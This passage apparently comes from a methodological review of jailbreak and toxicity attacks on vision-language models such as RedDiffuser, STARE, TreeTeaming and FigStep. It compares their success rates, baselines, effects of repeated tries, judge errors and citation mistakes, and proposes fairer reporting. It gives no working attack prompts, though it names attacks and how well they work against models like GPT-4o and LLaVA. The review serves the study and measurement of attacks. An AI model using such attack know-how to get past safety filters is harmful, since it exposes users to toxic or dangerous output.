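The baselines for toxic continuation differ even more. When given text alone, LLaVA gave toxic replies to 58.0% of the sentences in RedDiffuser's main set and 70.5% of those in its held-out set, but to only 5.2% of those in STARE.

The two papers used different models and different sentences. RedDiffuser tested LLaVA-1.5 on a subset of RealToxicityPrompts chosen for provoking toxic continuations. STARE tested LLaVA-1.6, which is built on another language model, on 1,000 sentences sampled from the whole collection. The sentences probably matter more, because the same gap appears with Gemini. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave toxic replies to 76.2% of RedDiffuser's sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.2% of STARE's. But the model also matters, because Llama 3.2 Vision gave toxic replies to only 15.0% of RedDiffuser's sentences. Running one version of LLaVA on both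 samples would separate the two causes.

The baselines differ so much that the size of an attack's effect depends on how one expresses it. The table compares each system's best result with text alone.

| Gain over text alone | RedDiffuser, main set | RedDiffuser, held-out set | STARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in percentage points | 10.7 | 8.9 | 26.2 |
| New rate divided by old rate | 1.2 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
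| Net share of harmless replies that became toxic | 25% | 30% | 28% |

STARE looks far stronger if we divide the rates, but about equal if we count how many harmless replies became toxic. The two attacks come out about equal partly by coincidence, because STARE also edits the text. Still, a claim that one attack is several times as effective as another means little without the baseline.

The denominator can also change within a paper. Wang and Ma tested RedDiffuser with two image filters in front of LLaVA, and a blocked picture produced no reply. The share of toxic replies was 37.5% with ordinary generated pictures and 69.4% with a version of RedDiffuser trained with the filters in place. But the filters let through 50.0% of the ordinary pictures and 94.5% of the others. Among the pictures that reached LLaVA, the toxic share was therefore 75.0% for the ordinary ones and 73.4% for RedDiffuser's.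 The whole increase came from more pictures passing the filters. The 69.4% is a fair measure of the filters and LLaVA together, but it doesn't show that the trained pictures had a stronger effect on LLaVA. (The comparison is approximate, because the pictures that passed did not all go with the same sentences.)

### The effect of repeated tries

An attack with a 10% chance of success per try succeeds about 65% of the time over ten tries, but only if the tries are independent. Real questions differ in difficulty, so extra tries raise the success rate by less than that. The table shows three targets that all fail 10% of the time on a single try. The first fails 10% of the time on every question. The second fails 20% of the time on half the questions and never on the rest. The third always fails on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest.

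| Tries | 10% on every question | 20% on half the questions | Always on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 21 | 89% | 50% | 10% |
| 75 | 100% | 50% | 10% |

The last two rows correspond to IDEATOR's limit and TreeTeaming's, if a question counts as a success when any strategy works. Readers can infer almost nothing about the first try from a success rate after 75 tries, and little about what a persistent attacker could do from a rate after one. A developer may want to know both rates, since an ordinary user sends a request once or twice and an attacker can keep going, but listing them in the same column is misleading.

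Even a single paper can test attacks under different conditions. Li and colleagues gave the fixed attacks five answers per test case and allowed SI-Attack 20 queries, while TreeTeaming could make five attempts with each strategy. A fixed attack's five answers also all respond to the same picture and text, whereas TreeTeaming revises its test case after each failure. This difference must account for some of TreeTeaming's lead over the fixed attacks. But it can't explain a gap as large as the one on GPT-4o, where TreeTeaming scored 87.6% and FigStep 3.4%, unless FigStep would have kept adding successes with more answers.

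Training requires additional queries, which matter less to a company that tests a new model every week than to someone who wants to test one model once.

### What a judge's errors do to the rate

Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

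Suppose s is 90% and f is 5%. A target that never gives a harmful answer then has a measured rate of 5%, one with a true rate of 10% has a measured rate of 13.5%, and one with a true rate of 80% has a measured rate of 73%. The judge's errors therefore raise low rates and lower high ones. A true gap of 70 points between two targets shrinks to 59.5 because the formula multiplies every gap by s − f, here 0.85. This holds only if s and f are the same for both targets. If they aren't, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are equal, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed.

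A judge's false alarms matter most when the reported rate is low. TreeTeaming's 3.4% for FigStep is based on the worst of five answers. A judge with an independent 0.7% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer would produce about that rate even if GPT-4o had never given a harmful answer.

The evidence on judges in these papers is mostly about whether two automatic judges agree with each other. The largest comparison, by Cui and colleagues, covers 1,680 of GPT-4o's answers to MAMJ. The GPT-4o judge classified 1,378 of them as harmful and the Seed 2.0 judge 1,363, which Cui and colleagues take as a sign of close agreement. But two judges can reach similar totals while flagging different answers. Judging by the counts in each scenario, these two must have disagreed on at least 39 answers and could have disagreed on about 600. Two judges that flagged answers at random at these rates would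 still agree 70% of the time. The number of answers on which the judges agreed would be much more informative than the two totals.

The measured direction of an effect can even depend on which classifier scores the replies. On RedDiffuser's main set, adding one ordinary generated picture lowered the share of toxic replies from 58.0% to 55.7% according to Detoxify but raised it from 53.0% to 55.3% according to Perspective API. Each change amounts to three replies, so neither is good evidence of an effect. The two classifiers also cover somewhat different categories, such as sexually explicit language for Perspective API and insults for Detoxify.

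TreeTeaming compares an automatic checker with a human annotator, though on whether test cases followed their strategy rather than on harm. The two agreed on about 90% of the cases, but the checker missed 15 of the 27 that didn't follow their strategy. Overall agreement was still high because most cases did follow it. A harm judge could similarly miss many of the harmful answers from a model that rarely gives them. This one example doesn't show how common the problem is, and agreement on strategies may differ from agreement on harm.

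### Errors in citing rivals

Some differences between papers are mistakes. Li and colleagues list 0.56, one of Arondight's text-variety scores, as its image-variety score. This error makes Arondight's images appear to be the second most varied in their comparison, behind TreeTeaming's at 0.64 and ahead of TRUST-VLM's at 0.50.

In its main results, the same paper gives TreeTeaming 87.60% on GPT-4o and TRUST-VLM 82.04%, but its appendix mistakenly swaps the two figures, making TRUST-VLM appear to have won. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues write that a small change to FigStep's pictures raised its success rate to 84.10%, but that figure is the size of the increase, and the new rate was 87.50%.

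Even correctly copied figures are hard to compare. Li and colleagues took figures from the Arondight and TRUST-VLM papers, each of which used its own judge, questions and number of tries. Li and colleagues tried to match the number of tries by using TRUST-VLM's results after five revisions, but for GPT-4o the only published result was after 50 revisions.

### The age of the tested models

Most of the target models are old. Arondight tested models from early 2024 or before. GPT-4o, the main commercial target for TreeTeaming and MAMJ, has had several successors, as has Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RedDiffuser appeared at a conference in November 2026, but its three targets (LLaVA-1.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 Vision) date from 2023 and 2024.

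The newest targets in these papers are GPT-5.4, which Mao and colleagues tested, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Seed 2.0, which Cui and colleagues tested. None came out in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The success rates therefore describe earlier generations, and the rates for current models could be lower or higher. A company may have trained a new model on these attacks, but a more capable model may also understand some pictures that an older one could not, as happened with MML.

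Old models are still useful as a common reference if everyone tests the same version. Open models suit this purpose best because their weights stay available. A company can update or withdraw a commercial model, and a name such as GPT-4o may cover several versions.

### What a comparable report would contain

Two papers' results would be comparable if both tested at least one open model with fixed weights and a current commercial model identified by its exact version and test dates. Both would also use the same published questions, report the rate for each category so that readers could reweight or omit categories, and state whether they counted blocked inputs as failures or excluded them from the total.

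A fair comparison would give each attack the same number of tries and report the success rate after every try. The baselines would include the plain request repeated that many times, and the attack's text with an ordinary picture. It would report training queries separately. Repeating each full run several times, including the training or search, would show how much of an attack's lead could be due to chance.

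People would also check a random sample of the judge's decisions, for each attack and each target. This takes less work than it might seem. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 answers. People read 100 of the flagged answers and find that 90 are harmful, then read 100 of the others and find five that the judge missed. The corrected rate is

0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 30.5%

with a margin of error of about 3.5 points from the checking. If people had confirmed only 60 of the 100 flagged answers to a second attack, with the same five misses, its corrected rate would be 21.5%, although the judge gave both attacks 30%.

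Finally, the researchers would release the verdict on every answer and give other researchers controlled access to any answers too dangerous to publish. Others could then apply a new judge, count fewer tries or drop a category without attacking the model again, which may be impossible once its developer has withdrawn it.
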